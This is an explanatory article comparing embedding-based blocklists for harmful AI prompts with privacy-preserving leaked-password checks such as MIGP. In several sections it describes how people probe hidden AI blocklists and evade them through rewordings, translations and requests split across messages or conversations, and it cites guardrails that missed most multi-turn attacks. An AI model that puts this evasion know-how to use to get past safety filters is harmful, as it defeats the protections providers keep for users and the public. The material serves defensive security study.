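# Paraphrase-tolerant blocklists for harmful AI requests, and whether users can be kept from probing them

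## What a blocklist for AI requests does and what has to stay secret

A blocklist for AI requests is a stored set of prompts that a model provider already knows to be harmful. When someone sends a request to a chatbot or an image generator, software compares it with the list and blocks it if it matches an entry. People can ask for the same thing in many different words, so a blocklist is of little use unless it also catches rewordings. Users can't see the list, but they can probe it by sending requests, watching which ones are blocked, and trying to work out what it contains. It is not obvious that a provider can catch paraphrases and also prevent probing.

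Password security has a similar problem. Some services warn people when a password resembles a leaked one, because attackers try small variants of leaked passwords (credential tweaking). These services also have to stop users from extracting the leaked passwords through repeated queries.

### One entry and its rewordings

As a harmless example, suppose a theatre runs a chatbot for visitors and does not want it to explain the tricks in the show. Its blocklist has one entry, "How does the magician saw a woman in half?" A visitor might type exactly that, replace "woman" with "lady", or write "Explain the secret of the box trick where the assistant seems to be cut in two." The same explanation would answer all three requests, so the theatre would like to block them all.

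The simplest way to compare texts by computer is to compare their hashes. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code of fixed length, and the same text always gives the same code. With a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts that share a code. If two codes match, the texts are virtually certain to be identical, so the theatre would practically never block an innocent question by accident. Thomas, Meiklejohn and colleagues (2023) chose SHA-256 for this reason in *Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting*, which describes their design for phones to check links, documents and images against a list of harmful ones.

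A cryptographic hash changes completely when the wording changes even slightly. Replacing "lady" with "woman" produces a hash that looks unrelated to the original, so software that compares hashes finds the exact copy and misses the other two requests. Ignoring capitals and punctuation before hashing lets it catch a few trivial variants, but not synonyms. Hua, Namavari and colleagues (2021) point out in *Increasing Adversarial Uncertainty to Scale Private Similarity Testing* that minor cropping or a change of file format is enough to make exact matching fail for images too.

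A blocklist could contain telltale words instead of whole prompts. But if the theatre bans the word "saw", it blocks a visitor who wants to cut a plank and lets through a box-trick request that avoids the word. In *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026) find both faults in keyword and pattern filters generally. These filters are fast and need little computation, but they flag many innocent prompts and can be defeated by paraphrases or synonyms.

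### Matching by meaning

The theatre needs a code that changes little when the meaning changes little. An embedding is meant to be such a code. It is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, and the model is trained to give texts of similar meaning nearby embeddings. The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings pictured as arrows. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If every arrow has length 1, multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products gives the cosine similarity.

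Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the theatre's entry has the embedding (0.8, 0.6) and the box-trick request has (0.6, 0.8). Their similarity is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. The table gives invented scores of this kind for six requests.

| Request | Same hash as the entry? | Similarity to the entry | Asks for the secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
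| How does the magician saw a woman in half? | Yes | 1.00 | Yes |
| How does the magician saw a lady in half? | No | 0.99 | Yes |
| Explain the secret of the box trick where the assistant seems to be cut in two. | No | 0.96 | Yes |
| The box-trick request, in Spanish | No | 0.92 | Yes |
| Who was the first magician to saw a woman in half? | No | 0.94 | No |
| How do I saw a plank in half? | No | 0.28 | No |

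The theatre now has to choose a similarity threshold, the score at or above which a request counts as a match. A near match is one based on similarity rather than identity. At a threshold of 0.95, the chatbot blocks the first three requests but misses the Spanish one. This is a false negative, a request that should have matched and did not. At 0.90, it catches the Spanish request but also blocks the question about the history of magic, which is a false positive, a harmless request wrongly flagged. No threshold gets all six right, because the harmless history question scores higher than the Spanish rewording. How often real embeddings produce such overlaps has to be measured, but choosing a threshold always means trading one kind of error against the other.

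The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the system wrongly flags. Even a low rate matters, because nearly all requests to a general chatbot are harmless. At a rate of one in a thousand, a service that receives ten million harmless requests a day turns away ten thousand of them.

A working system of this kind looks much like the theatre's, only larger. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) describes one whose entries are jailbreaks, prompts written to get a model past its safety training. The researchers took 15,237 unsafe prompts from a public English dataset, removed duplicates, very short prompts and malformed ones, and ran the rest past two existing safety models, keeping a prompt if at least one of the two judged it unsafe. This left 13,811 entries. An embedding model that handles many languages turns each entry into 1,024 numbers. For a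 new request x with embedding f(x), the system computes

s(x) = the largest value of f(x) · c over all entries c

and blocks the request if s(x) is at or above the threshold, which the researchers set using prompts they had held back for the purpose. So only the nearest entry counts, and a request that lies moderately close to a hundred entries passes if it is not close enough to any one of them. Nobody has to retrain a model to extend such a list. One adds an embedding and the list is longer.

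Whatever threshold is set, the method only recognises requests that resemble something already on the list. Jaiswal and colleagues note that a new kind of attack may lie in a different region of the embedding space, and that attackers can adapt their prompts to keep the similarity low. Keeping the entries secret matters for the second problem, because someone who knows them can adapt far more easily.

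### Where lists stand among other safeguards

Lists play a fairly small part in the defences that providers describe publicly. Those defences rely mostly on the model's own refusals, which it learns in training, and on classifiers, separate models that have learned from examples to sort permitted content from forbidden. Because a classifier doesn't match requests against a list, it can in principle recognise a harmful request unlike any that came before. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) puts classifiers at the centre of real-time detection; they are versions of its Claude model with special instructions or extra training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes trained refusals, system-level classifiers and offline detection of misuse as three layers of defence for a model with strong hacking abilities. On OpenAI's own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, the model refused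 91.5% of requests, leaving about one in twelve for the other layers to catch. OpenAI also warns that the checks will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, so replacing a list with a classifier does not eliminate false positives.

OpenAI's image generators show how the role of blocklists has shifted. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) lists textual blocklists as a separate layer alongside refusals and classifiers for prompts and images. After an early trial produced about 3,500 images of public figures, the company extended the blocklist for specific names. Testers could also get images of what looked like blood by rewording the request as "red liquid". For a later model, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes policy checks by a language model before generation and a safety model that reasons about the inputs and the finished image, but it doesn't mention a blocklist. The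 omission may not mean much, because OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), a general overview published between the two system cards, includes both blocklists and hash-matching among the company's guardrails.

Cloud companies that sell access to models also offer blocklists to their customers, though mostly simpler ones. These blocklists contain terms or patterns, not whole harmful prompts. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes word filters that work by exact match, alongside filters for harmful categories and for topics the customer wants to rule out. Microsoft lets customers of its Foundry service list up to 10,000 terms, each either an exact string or a search pattern. Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry* describes default settings that include blocklists.

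Classifiers generalise better than lists, but lists are still worth keeping, largely because they are faster to update. Microsoft says a new term takes effect in about five minutes, while training a custom classifier on its Content Safety service can take several hours. For incidents that are still unfolding, Microsoft offers an intermediate option that matches text by meaning, using embedding search and a lightweight classifier. Of the products described here, this comes closest to a paraphrase-tolerant blocklist.

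### The two secrets

First, the list itself may have to stay secret. Anyone who reads the theatre's list learns which questions the chatbot will block and can look for one that it won't. Thomas and colleagues give this as a main reason companies have kept such lists on their own servers, because an attacker who has the list can use it to get better at evasion efficiently. They cite the messaging app Signal, which publishes nearly all of its code but not its spam filter because, its developers wrote, "spammers would just read it and adjust their tactics".

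The entries may also be harmful to read, because a reader could use any jailbreaks on the list that work. How much harm a leak would do depends largely on where the entries came from. The 13,811 prompts in the codebook study came from a public dataset, so a leak would reveal only which of them the filter holds. A leaked list that a provider had compiled from attacks on its own model could reveal attacks that aren't public. Thomas and colleagues mention two other reasons entries can be sensitive. They can cause embarrassment, as when a respectable website is on a list of phishing pages because criminals broke into it, and they can contain personal information. A prompt list built from real users' requests could easily contain personal information.

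Knowing how a blocklist compares requests also helps people evade it, even if they don't know its entries. PhotoDNA, a service that checks images against known abuse material, keeps its hashing method hidden. Hua and colleagues consider this an advantage because malicious users try to alter a listed image until it no longer registers as similar. For prompts, the corresponding details are the embedding model and the similarity threshold.

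The second secret is the user's request. People ask chatbots about their illnesses and their employers, and a check for harmful content has to process those requests along with the rest. Thomas and colleagues distinguish two kinds of privacy here. Request privacy means that whoever runs the check cannot tell a query about one item from a query about any other. Verdict privacy means that they do not learn whether the item matched. Verdict privacy matters because learning of a match reveals a good deal about the request, and a false positive may bring an innocent person under suspicion.

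Their definition of blocklist privacy protects the list from the user, who should learn nothing from the exchange except the verdict on the item he asked about. The definition is sensible, but it still allows probing, because the system is supposed to give those verdicts. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a phishing operator who poses as an ordinary user and checks each of his own pages to see which are on the list.

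### Three settings

Which of the two secrets is at stake depends on who holds the list and who can read the request.

A chatbot on a company's servers normally has to read a request in order to answer it. Microsoft, for instance, runs every prompt and every answer through a set of classifiers. Since the provider already sees the request, elaborate cryptography to hide it would protect nothing. The list still has to be hidden from users, who could learn about it from the chatbot's answers. Systems differ in how much those answers reveal. If a chatbot only declines, the user cannot tell whether a list, a classifier or the model's own training was responsible. When a custom blocklist stops a prompt on Microsoft's service, the error message identifies the blocklist that matched. This is useful to the developer who wrote the list, but it becomes a leak if the developer's application passes the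 message on to the public.

Both the list and users' requests are harder to keep secret when the list belongs to another organisation. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against child sexual abuse imagery, maintains lists for more than 200 member companies. According to the foundation's *Our Dynamic Lists*, these include over 3.2 million hashes of criminal images and videos, and a list of the words and codes that offenders use to disguise such material. The foundation shares the keyword list only with members. In *Generative AI Model Providers*, it invites AI companies to use the hashes to stop known images from reaching their tools. OpenAI uses the foundation's blocklists, and Anthropic compares hashes of uploaded images with databases of known abuse material. In arrangements like these, the owner gives the provider a copy of the list and trusts the provider to guard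 it. The alternative is for the provider to send its users' requests to the owner, which reveals those requests.

Sometimes the owner cannot share everything it knows. The US National Nuclear Security Administration spent a year testing Anthropic's models, then wrote a list of signs that a conversation concerns nuclear weapons rather than nuclear energy or medicine. Anthropic reports that the agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to be shared, and that the company then turned it into a classifier.

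In the third setting, the check runs on the user's own device or on text that the provider cannot read because it is encrypted. The provider should not see the request, and the user should not see the list, although some form of it may have to be stored on the user's device. For AI, this setting matters mainly where the model runs on the device or where an assistant works inside an encrypted messaging app. Sending a similarity hash instead of the content doesn't keep the content secret because, as Hua and colleagues explain, the service can compare the hash with those of many known images until it finds a match.

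It also matters whether the user wants the check to work. Hua and colleagues designed their system to warn people about misinformation, and they concede that a check that shows its result only to the user may not suit material the recipient wants to have. Thomas and colleagues do not try to defend against users who tamper with the check on their own device. Someone who sends a harmful request to an AI model has good reason to tamper, unlike someone who checks whether her password has leaked. Private lookups in a hidden list are already well developed for passwords.

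## Checking a password against leaked passwords and their variants

Criminals who steal passwords from one website usually try them on others. This attack, called credential stuffing, works because people reuse passwords. *Beyond Credential Stuffing* (Pal, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) grouped 1.4 billion leaked pairs of email addresses and passwords by person, and found that an attacker who knows one of a person's passwords can get into another of that person's accounts about 40% of the time by trying the same password.

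A website can make people replace a leaked password, but many of them change as little as possible. Cloudflare's *Privacy-Preserving Compromised Credential Checking* (2021) gives the example of someone who changes their password every year, from "amazon20$" to "amazon21$". Anyone who has the old password can guess the new one, which is why credential tweaking works.

To find out how well tweaking works, Pal, Daniel and colleagues trained a neural network, pass2path, on pairs of passwords that belonged to the same person. It predicts the edits that turn one password into the other, which worked much better than predicting the second password directly, a method that did no better than earlier attacks. In simulations, pass2path got into 48% of accounts within 1,000 guesses, and still got into 16% when the simulated websites rejected exact leaked passwords. The researchers then tried it on real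 accounts at Cornell University, which already screened for leaked passwords. It guessed the passwords to 1,316 of the 15,665 active accounts that appeared in public breaches, or 8.4%. That is about half the simulated 16%, but these were live accounts and the university had defences in place.

Guessing has improved since. *Targeted Password Guessing Using k-Nearest Neighbors* (Li and Wang, 2026) compared a new model with pass2path on the same data, leaving out people who had reused a password exactly. With 100 guesses per account, the new model succeeded against 25.4% of ordinary users and pass2path against 15.3%. The new model can sometimes guess changes of meaning as well as spelling, such as "Shark0301" to "Bear03", but these made up only 636 of the roughly 35,000 passwords it cracked. Most of the rest were small edits or popular passwords.

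### Services that look for exact matches

The usual defence is a service that holds a large collection of leaked passwords and lets people check theirs against it. Troy Hunt's Have I Been Pwned was the first major one open to the public. Hunt added a list of 320 million leaked passwords after the US standards agency NIST told websites to compare new passwords with known compromised ones, as he explains in *I've Just Launched "Pwned Passwords" V2 With Half a Billion Passwords*. All major browsers and various password managers now warn users about leaked passwords, according to *An Analysis of the Security, Usability, and Automation Capabilities of Password Update* (2025).

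A user shouldn't have to hand over a password to find out whether it is safe. Users of Hunt's service at first sent the password's full hash, but since 2018 they have sent only the beginning of the hash. The service returns every listed hash that starts the same way, and the user's software looks for the full hash among them. A group of entries that share a hash prefix is called a bucket.

A prefix reveals less than a full hash, but it still helps an attacker, who can discard every guess whose hash starts differently. In *Protocols for Checking Compromised Credentials*, Li, Pal and colleagues (2019) simulated an attacker who knows a person's username and has seen the prefix that person sent to Hunt's service. When the person's password had not leaked, the attacker guessed it within 1,000 tries 71% of the time, about twelve times the success rate without the prefix. Google's Password Checkup,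 launched in 2019, originally had a similar weakness because its prefix came from a hash of the username and password together. Li and colleagues and a team at Google independently proposed computing the prefix from the username alone. The prefix then reveals nothing about the password, as long as the password doesn't depend on the username.

Google's service checks whether a username and password leaked together, whereas Hunt's list flags any password that has leaked for anyone. Checking pairs gives fewer false alarms because many people choose the same passwords.

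Services that look for exact matches can't help with breaches that nobody has disclosed, as *PassREfinder-FL* (2025) points out. They also miss variants of leaked passwords. If "yhTgi456" has leaked and someone now uses "yhTgi4567", the two hashes are unrelated, so the service reports no problem.

### How MIGP finds a near match

*Might I Get Pwned* (Pal, Islam and colleagues, 2021) describes MIGP, a service designed to close the second gap. It takes a username and password and gives one of three answers. "Match" means that this password has leaked with this username, "similar" means that a password like it has, and "none" means neither.

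*Beyond Credential Stuffing* also describes a way to compute embeddings for passwords, so the service could have compared those instead. But a user who sends an embedding to the service may give away the password. Cryptography can hide the embeddings while two computers compare them, but this took 16 seconds for a bucket of 10,000 leaked pairs, even without network delays. The alternatives took less than a second.

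MIGP uses variant generation instead. For each leaked password, the service also generates and stores the variants people are most likely to make. A near match to the leaked password then becomes an exact match to one of its variants, which the existing protocols can find quickly.

The service can't store the passwords as plain hashes, because anyone who downloaded a bucket could hash millions of guesses at home and see which ones were in it. It stores codes that depend on a secret key, k. For a username u and password w, the code is

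F(u, w) = H2(u, w, H1(u, w)^k)

H1 is a hash function whose output is an element of a mathematical group, a set whose elements can be multiplied together. In MIGP, the elements are points on an elliptic curve. Raising an element to the power k is easy if you know k, but nobody knows a practical way to work out k from the result. H2 is another hash function, which turns its whole input into a short code, 128 bits long in the researchers' prototype.

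Computing the keyed code takes both the user's password and the service's key, but neither side should reveal its secret to the other. An oblivious pseudorandom function (OPRF) is a two-party computation that gives the user the code without showing the service the password. The user's software first blinds H1(u, w) by raising it to a random power r, then sends the result to the service. The service raises this to the power k and sends it back, and the user's software then undoes r.

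An example with small numbers shows why this works. Suppose the group consists of whole numbers, and after every multiplication we keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. Let H1(u, w) be 4 and the secret key be 5. The user needs 4⁵, which is 1,024 and leaves a remainder of 12.

1. The user's software picks r = 3, calculates 4³ = 64, and sends the remainder, 18.
2. The service raises 18 to the power 5 and returns the remainder, 3.
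3. The user's software raises 3 to the power 4, which gives 81, with a remainder of 12.

Raising to the power 4 undoes raising to the power 3 because doing both raises the number to the power 12. In this group the powers of 4 repeat every 11 steps, so the twelfth power is the same as the first. The user now has 12 without knowing the key. The service received only 18, which could equally have come from any other password with a different r. Real groups are too large for anyone to try every possibility.

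### One password from start to finish

Suppose Nadia's old password, "Maple7", has leaked from a shopping site. When she chooses a new password elsewhere, her browser checks it with MIGP.

The service calculates the code for Nadia's username with "Maple7" in advance and stores it unchanged. It then generates variants using the ten rules that Pal and colleagues use for short lists: "Maple", "maple7", "Mapl", "Map", "0Maple7", "Maple71", "aMaple7", "qMaple7", "aple7" and "Maple70". The service calculates a code for each of these and flips the code's last binary digit before storing it, to mark it as belonging to a variant. If the code for "maple7" ends in 1011, the stored version ends in 1010.

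All eleven codes go into the bucket for Nadia's username. If the bucket number is the first 20 binary digits of the username's hash, there are just over a million buckets. The researchers' 1.14 billion leaked pairs would then average about 1,100 per bucket, before adding variants. Without buckets, each check would require downloading the whole list, which is about 15 gigabytes even without variants.

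Nadia now types "maple7". Her browser sends the bucket number and the blinded password. The service returns the blinded value raised to the power k, along with the whole bucket. The browser removes the blinding and calculates the code ending in 1011. This code isn't in the bucket, so the browser flips the last digit, finds the code ending in 1010, and reports "similar". If she had typed "Maple7", the browser would have found the unflipped code and reported "match".

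The browser makes the comparison, so the service does not learn the result. The service sees only the bucket number, which reveals a little about the username. Nadia can't read the other codes in the bucket, because testing each guess requires the service to do another calculation with the key. She has to trust the service to send the right bucket, since a dishonest service could send a wrong one to make a leaked password look safe. Pal and colleagues doubt that attackers would gain much from this.

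### Variants from the service, the user or both

The user's software can also generate variants of the password the user has just typed. It sends a blinded version of each one and reports "similar" if any is in the bucket. Pal and colleagues write n for the number of variants the service makes per leaked password and m for the number the user's software makes. Setting both to zero gives an exact-match service.

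When both the service and the browser make variants, a variant from one can match a variant from the other. Suppose Nadia tries "Maple8". None of the service's ten variants of "Maple7" is "Maple8", so with n = 10 and m = 0 the answer is "none". But if her browser also applies the ten rules, it deletes the last character and gets "Maple", which is one of the variants the service has stored.

| Nadia's new password | Ten variants from the service | Ten from each side | Where they meet |
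|---|---|---|---|
| Maple7 | Match | Match | Maple7 |
| maple7 | Similar | Similar | maple7 |
| Maple8 | None | Similar | Maple |
| Mapper | None | Similar | Map |
| tulip-harbour | None | None | Nowhere |

The drawback is false positives. "Mapper" has little to do with "Maple7", but both become "Map" without their last three characters. The warning about "Mapper" is a false positive if an attacker would be unlikely to guess it from "Maple7".

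If the service makes the variants, users need no new software, but the service has to store more data. With 100 variants per password, the prototype's storage grew from 15 gigabytes to about 1.5 terabytes, and a check took about 500 milliseconds, compared with 126 milliseconds for an exact check with the same number of buckets. When the user's software made all 100 variants, storage stayed at 15 gigabytes and a check took 476 milliseconds. The user's software could also tailor the variants to the user's other passwords, which the service never sees. When the service and the user's software each made ten variants, storage was 0.2 terabytes and a check took 440 milliseconds.

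Letting users make variants weakens security. The values arrive blinded, so the service can't tell ten variants of one password from ten unrelated guesses. Someone trying to extract leaked passwords therefore gets more guesses per query. *Breach Extraction Attacks* (2023) is devoted to this threat. Pal and colleagues advise against user-made variants when the leaked data is sensitive.

### How many risky passwords the variants catch

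To measure detection, Pal and colleagues took pairs of passwords from the same person, one from a simulated breach and one standing in for a current password. They called a pair vulnerable if pass2path could guess the current password from the leaked one within 1,000 tries, and safe otherwise. They then ran each method on 10,000 vulnerable pairs and 10,000 safe pairs, counting any flag on a safe pair as a false positive.

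| Method | Vulnerable pairs flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 variants from one side | 52.6% | 0.0% |
| 100 variants from one side | 69.3% | 0.1% |
| 10 variants from each side | 89.9% | 2.9% |
| 10 from each side, rules chosen to work together | 93.5% | 4.5% |
| Embeddings, threshold 0.83 | 67.9% | 2.0% |
| Embeddings, threshold 0.75 | 87.6% | 4.7% |
| Embeddings, threshold 0.5 | 99.1% | 14.0% |

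Ten well-chosen variants on one side catch half the vulnerable passwords with almost no false alarms. Going from 10 to 100 adds only about 17 percentage points, because people's habits are so predictable that the first few rules catch most of what 100 would. In a sample of vulnerable pairs, deleting the last character explained 27.7% and changing the case of the first letter explained 20.6%. Using ten variants on each side catches 20 percentage points more than using 100 on one side, but produces many more false alarms.

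The embeddings catch almost everything at the loosest setting but flag one safe pair in seven. Variants do better at a similar false positive rate. The jointly chosen rules catch 93.5% with a false positive rate of 4.5%, while embeddings catch 87.6% with a rate of 4.7%. So the researchers didn't lose accuracy by rejecting embeddings for being slow.

The researchers were surprised that simple rules also matched or beat the neural network for lists of up to 100 variants. The network did better on longer lists, where it could find rarer changes, and was four percentage points ahead of one rule-based method at 1,000 variants. Rules also take far less computation. For a bucket of 10,000 leaked pairs, generating and encoding 100 variants of each pair took half a second with the hand-written rules and three minutes with the network, which needed a graphics processor.

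All these rates depend on pass2path, which was used to label pairs as vulnerable or safe. A stronger attack, such as Li and Wang's model presumably is, would move some of the safe pairs into the vulnerable group. Some of the false positives here may therefore be warnings that users should now heed. For the same reason, the detection rates may be lower against today's attackers.

### How far an attacker still gets

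Flagging a password helps only if the user changes it to something harder to guess. In a second simulation, Pal and colleagues assumed that everyone does. They sampled 10,000 people whose current passwords each checking method had passed as safe, then attacked their accounts with pass2path. The attacker knew the leaked data and the rules for making variants, so it didn't guess passwords that the service would have flagged. It also had twice as much leaked data as the service. The table shows the share of accounts it got into.

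| Checking method | 10 guesses | 100 guesses | 1,000 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matches only | 10.1% | 13.4% | 16.3% |
| 10 variants from one side | 2.8% | 5.0% | 7.9% |
| 100 variants from one side | 1.9% | 3.0% | 5.2% |
| 10 variants from each side | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

MIGP cuts the success rate of 1,000-guess attacks from 16.3% to 1.4%, a reduction of about 91%. The paper's abstract gives 94% for these attacks, but that figure is for 10 guesses, where success falls from 10.1% to 0.6%. The 91% reduction is still large, but it requires ten variants from each side, an arrangement the researchers advise against for sensitive data. With 100 variants from the service alone, the reduction at 1,000 guesses is 68%.

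The column that matters most depends on how many wrong passwords a website allows. *Beyond Credential Stuffing* gives 10 as an example of a sensible limit. Li and Wang report that NIST recommends at most 100 attempts in 30 days, while ten of the most visited websites allow between 120 and 1,440 a day. Even at 120 a day, an attacker could make 1,000 guesses in little more than a week.

The simulation makes MIGP look less effective by giving the attacker so much information, but more effective by assuming that everyone heeds the warnings. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that many people don't, and that nobody yet knows how best to explain to users that their password is too similar to a leaked one. A website can avoid this problem by forcing users to change such passwords.

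### What Cloudflare built and what it runs now

Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for about a fifth of the web, worked with the researchers to put MIGP into use. In October 2021 it released the code and a public demonstration. It also used MIGP in a feature of its web application firewall, which screens traffic on its way to customers' websites. When someone logged in to a participating site, the firewall checked the username and password with MIGP and attached the result to the request it forwarded to the site. The person logging in didn't see the result unless the site showed it to them.

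This gives Nadia less privacy than a check run by her browser would, because the firewall is Cloudflare's own software and reads her password before the check begins. MIGP keeps the plain password from reaching the part of Cloudflare's system that holds the leaked data.

The deployed version was simpler than the best one in the simulations. It stored eight variants per leaked password and used none generated on the user's side. It used only leaked data already widely available on underground forums, so extraction was not an immediate concern. Cloudflare did not use slow hashing or remove common entries. The service answered half of all requests within 135 milliseconds and 95% within 573 milliseconds.

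Over one week, the service reported "similar" for one login attempt for every five it reported as an exact match, so checking for variants flagged 20% more attempts than exact matching alone would have. This is the only figure here from MIGP in real use, and it is hard to interpret because the attempts included mistyped passwords and attacks, and Cloudflare didn't record how many of the flagged passwords opened an account.

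Cloudflare has since deprecated that firewall feature and tells customers to switch to its successor, leaked credentials detection. According to Radwan and Zejnilovic's *Password reuse is rampant* (2025), the successor launched in September 2024 and the database holds over 15 billion records. They report that 41% of successful human logins on sites using Cloudflare's free plan involved a leaked password. They checked passwords alone, so the 41% includes logins by people who happened to choose the same password as someone whose account had leaked.

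The new service still checks for variants, but Cloudflare's *Leaked credentials detection* lists that result, "Similar Password Leaked", as requiring an Enterprise plan. Customers on the free plan learn only whether the exact password has leaked, and those on the Pro plan also learn whether it leaked with that username.

These checks probably still use MIGP, although the documentation doesn't specify this. Radwan and Zejnilovic mention a "privacy-preserving credential checking service" without naming the protocol, but the journalist Dan Goodin (2025) identified it as MIGP in a social media post. A version of Cloudflare's open-source library *migp-go* (2024), published the month the new service launched, still gives the address of a production MIGP server. Cloudflare doesn't publish how many variants the current service stores or how often it reports a similar password.

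## How harmful prompts resemble leaked passwords, and where they differ

Password checkers and prompt filters both compare what someone types with a hidden list, and both have to catch altered copies. Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of the two problems. The closest work is probably that of Hua and colleagues, who compare images privately with a hidden database of harmful ones. Their design adapts the buckets used in earlier private lookups, and one of them, Thomas Ristenpart, also worked on MIGP. The comparison below is therefore an inference from two separate literatures.

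| | Leaked passwords | Harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden entry | A username and its leaked password | A prompt the provider knows to be harmful |
| Altered copy | A small edit, such as "Maple8" for "Maple7" | The same request in other words or another language |
| Similarity test | Exact match with a variant generated in advance | Embedding similarity at or above a threshold |
| Who queries | The account holder's software, or a website at login | The provider's filter, for anyone who sends a request |
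| What a match triggers | A warning or a forced password change | A refusal |
| What a prober gains | Someone else's password | A wording that gets through, or entries to try on other models |

### A username narrows the search

When Nadia checks "maple7" with MIGP, only passwords that leaked with her username can match, which makes the warnings more accurate. Pal and colleagues found that flagging any leaked password, whoever it belonged to, produced 29% false alarms, and flagging everyone whose username had leaked produced 36%.

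Prompts have nothing like a username to narrow down which entries the filter must check. The provider may know who sent a request, but anyone can send any harmful prompt, so the filter has to compare each request with the whole list.

This means false positives can grow with the list. The filter scores each prompt by its similarity to the nearest entry, and adding entries can raise that score but never lower it. With MIGP, by contrast, adding a stranger's leaked password doesn't change Nadia's result. In one test of the filter in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, it wrongly flagged 63% of harmless English prompts with a quarter of the list and 80% with the full list, while the share of harmful prompts it caught rose only from 95% to 98%. A usable filter would need a much stricter threshold, but the trade-off would remain.

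A username also gives MIGP a fairly harmless way to choose a bucket, because the bucket number reveals nothing about Nadia's password. Without usernames, the choice has to depend on the content itself. In Hua and colleagues' design, the user's software picks some binary digits of an image's similarity hash, flips a few at random and sends them to the service, which selects the entries that roughly match those digits.

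These buckets had to hold 9.3% of the database on average to include similar images at least 95% of the time. The digits also revealed something about the image. A simulated attacker who concluded from them that a user had a particular known image was right less than half the time, so users had some protection, but it was far from complete. A prompt filter with buckets would presumably also have to choose between large buckets and revealing more of the request.

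The lack of usernames also lets someone probing a prompt filter test the whole list with every request, whereas someone probing MIGP has to pick a victim, and each guess tests only that person's entries. But a refusal from the prompt filter doesn't tell the prober which entry the request came close to.

### Predictable edits and open-ended rewordings

MIGP can generate useful variants in advance because people change their passwords in predictable ways. Adding, deleting or replacing one character can turn "Maple7" into any of more than 1,200 other passwords, but ten rules for generating variants catch about half the vulnerable passwords.

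Someone rewording a blocked prompt has much more freedom, because a model will respond to any wording it understands, while a website accepts only the exact password. Take the theatre's entry, "How does the magician saw a woman in half?" If there were four choices for each of five words, there would be 4⁵ = 1,024 versions, all with the same sentence structure. These would not include the question about the box trick or the Spanish one. The theatre could add many rewordings to its list, and each would also catch requests close to it, but it could never list them all. Prompt filters therefore need similarity scores, which MIGP does not.

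Another difference is that someone who rewords a refused prompt often wants to get past the filter, whereas someone who changes "Maple7" to "Maple8" isn't trying to escape a password checker and may not know one exists. The person rewording the prompt can keep moving further from the blocklist entry as long as the model still gives the answer he wants. Past habits therefore predict rewordings less reliably than they predict password changes.

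A harmful request can also be split across several messages. In *HE-Guardrail*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested three guardrails, which are checks outside a model that decide whether its answer should reach the user. The guardrails let through between 98.5% and 99.8% of one set of attacks, which worked towards a harmful goal over several messages. These guardrails were not blocklists, but a blocklist that checks each message separately would have the same difficulty if no message resembled an entry.

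A harmful request can also be spread across conversations. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gives the example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Password checking has no equivalent, because a password is always a single string.

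### How common each entry is

Researchers know a lot about which passwords people choose, because so many have leaked. Password popularity follows Zipf's law, meaning that a few passwords are very common and frequency falls steadily with rank. In one of Pal and colleagues' datasets, the million most common passwords made up less than half a percent of the distinct passwords, but 24% of users had one of them.

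Attackers have seen the same leaks, so they know which passwords to guess first. The service can use the same knowledge to remove the most common passwords and their variants from its hidden list. It can have the user's software warn about these separately, since nobody should use them whether or not they have leaked.

Much less is known about how often people send each harmful prompt. The test sets in these studies don't show how common each kind of prompt is in real use, because researchers chose how many of each to include. The codebook study mostly used samples of 500 safe and 500 unsafe prompts. Min and colleagues used 1,000 handwritten jailbreaks but only 100 from each of several other methods.

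Providers are in a better position than probers to learn which harmful prompts are common. According to OpenAI's documentation, the abuse-monitoring logs for its developer service can contain prompts, responses and classifier results, and the company normally keeps them for up to 30 days. A password service has no such advantage over attackers who have the same leaked data. The provider's advantage would be smaller if its list came mostly from public collections, where probers can find the same prompts.

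### When the person blocked is the adversary

People usually want to know if their password has leaked. *Protecting accounts from credential stuffing with password breach alerting* (Thomas, Pullman and colleagues, 2019) describes an asymmetry of knowledge in which attackers have billions of stolen usernames and passwords, while the owners don't know which of their accounts are at risk. A warning gives the owner information that an attacker may already have. The owner and the service both want to protect the account, and the attacker is usually someone else.

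With prompts, the person blocked may be the adversary. He already knows what he asked for, and the refusal is meant to stop him, not to help him. MIGP can leave the comparison to Nadia's browser because she has no reason to interfere, but someone who wanted a harmful answer could alter his software to ignore a match. The provider therefore has to run the check where he can't bypass it, or make the answer depend on the result.

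It also affects how much the service should explain. The better Nadia understands a warning, the more likely she is to choose a safe replacement. An equally clear explanation of why a prompt was refused would help an innocent user rephrase a question, but it would also help an adversary find wording that the filter misses.

False positives are worse for chatbot users than for Nadia. She can ignore an unnecessary warning unless the website forces her to change her password, but a chatbot user can't overrule a refusal.

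People extracting passwords and people seeking harmful answers also hope for different results. Someone extracting passwords wants a match, because it means he has found one, while a non-match only eliminates some guesses. Someone seeking a harmful answer wants the filter to find no match, because then his request goes through. He can succeed without learning a single entry, so keeping the list secret does not by itself prevent evasion. A prober who wants to collect the entries is more like the password attacker, since he can infer from a refusal that he may be close to one.

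Hua and colleagues make a similar distinction for images. They say warnings may work for misinformation, but for child abuse images, where the recipient may be an offender, the software would probably have to block the image automatically or notify an authority. They note that cryptographers have objected to systems that notify the platform, because companies or governments could misuse them to access encrypted messages.

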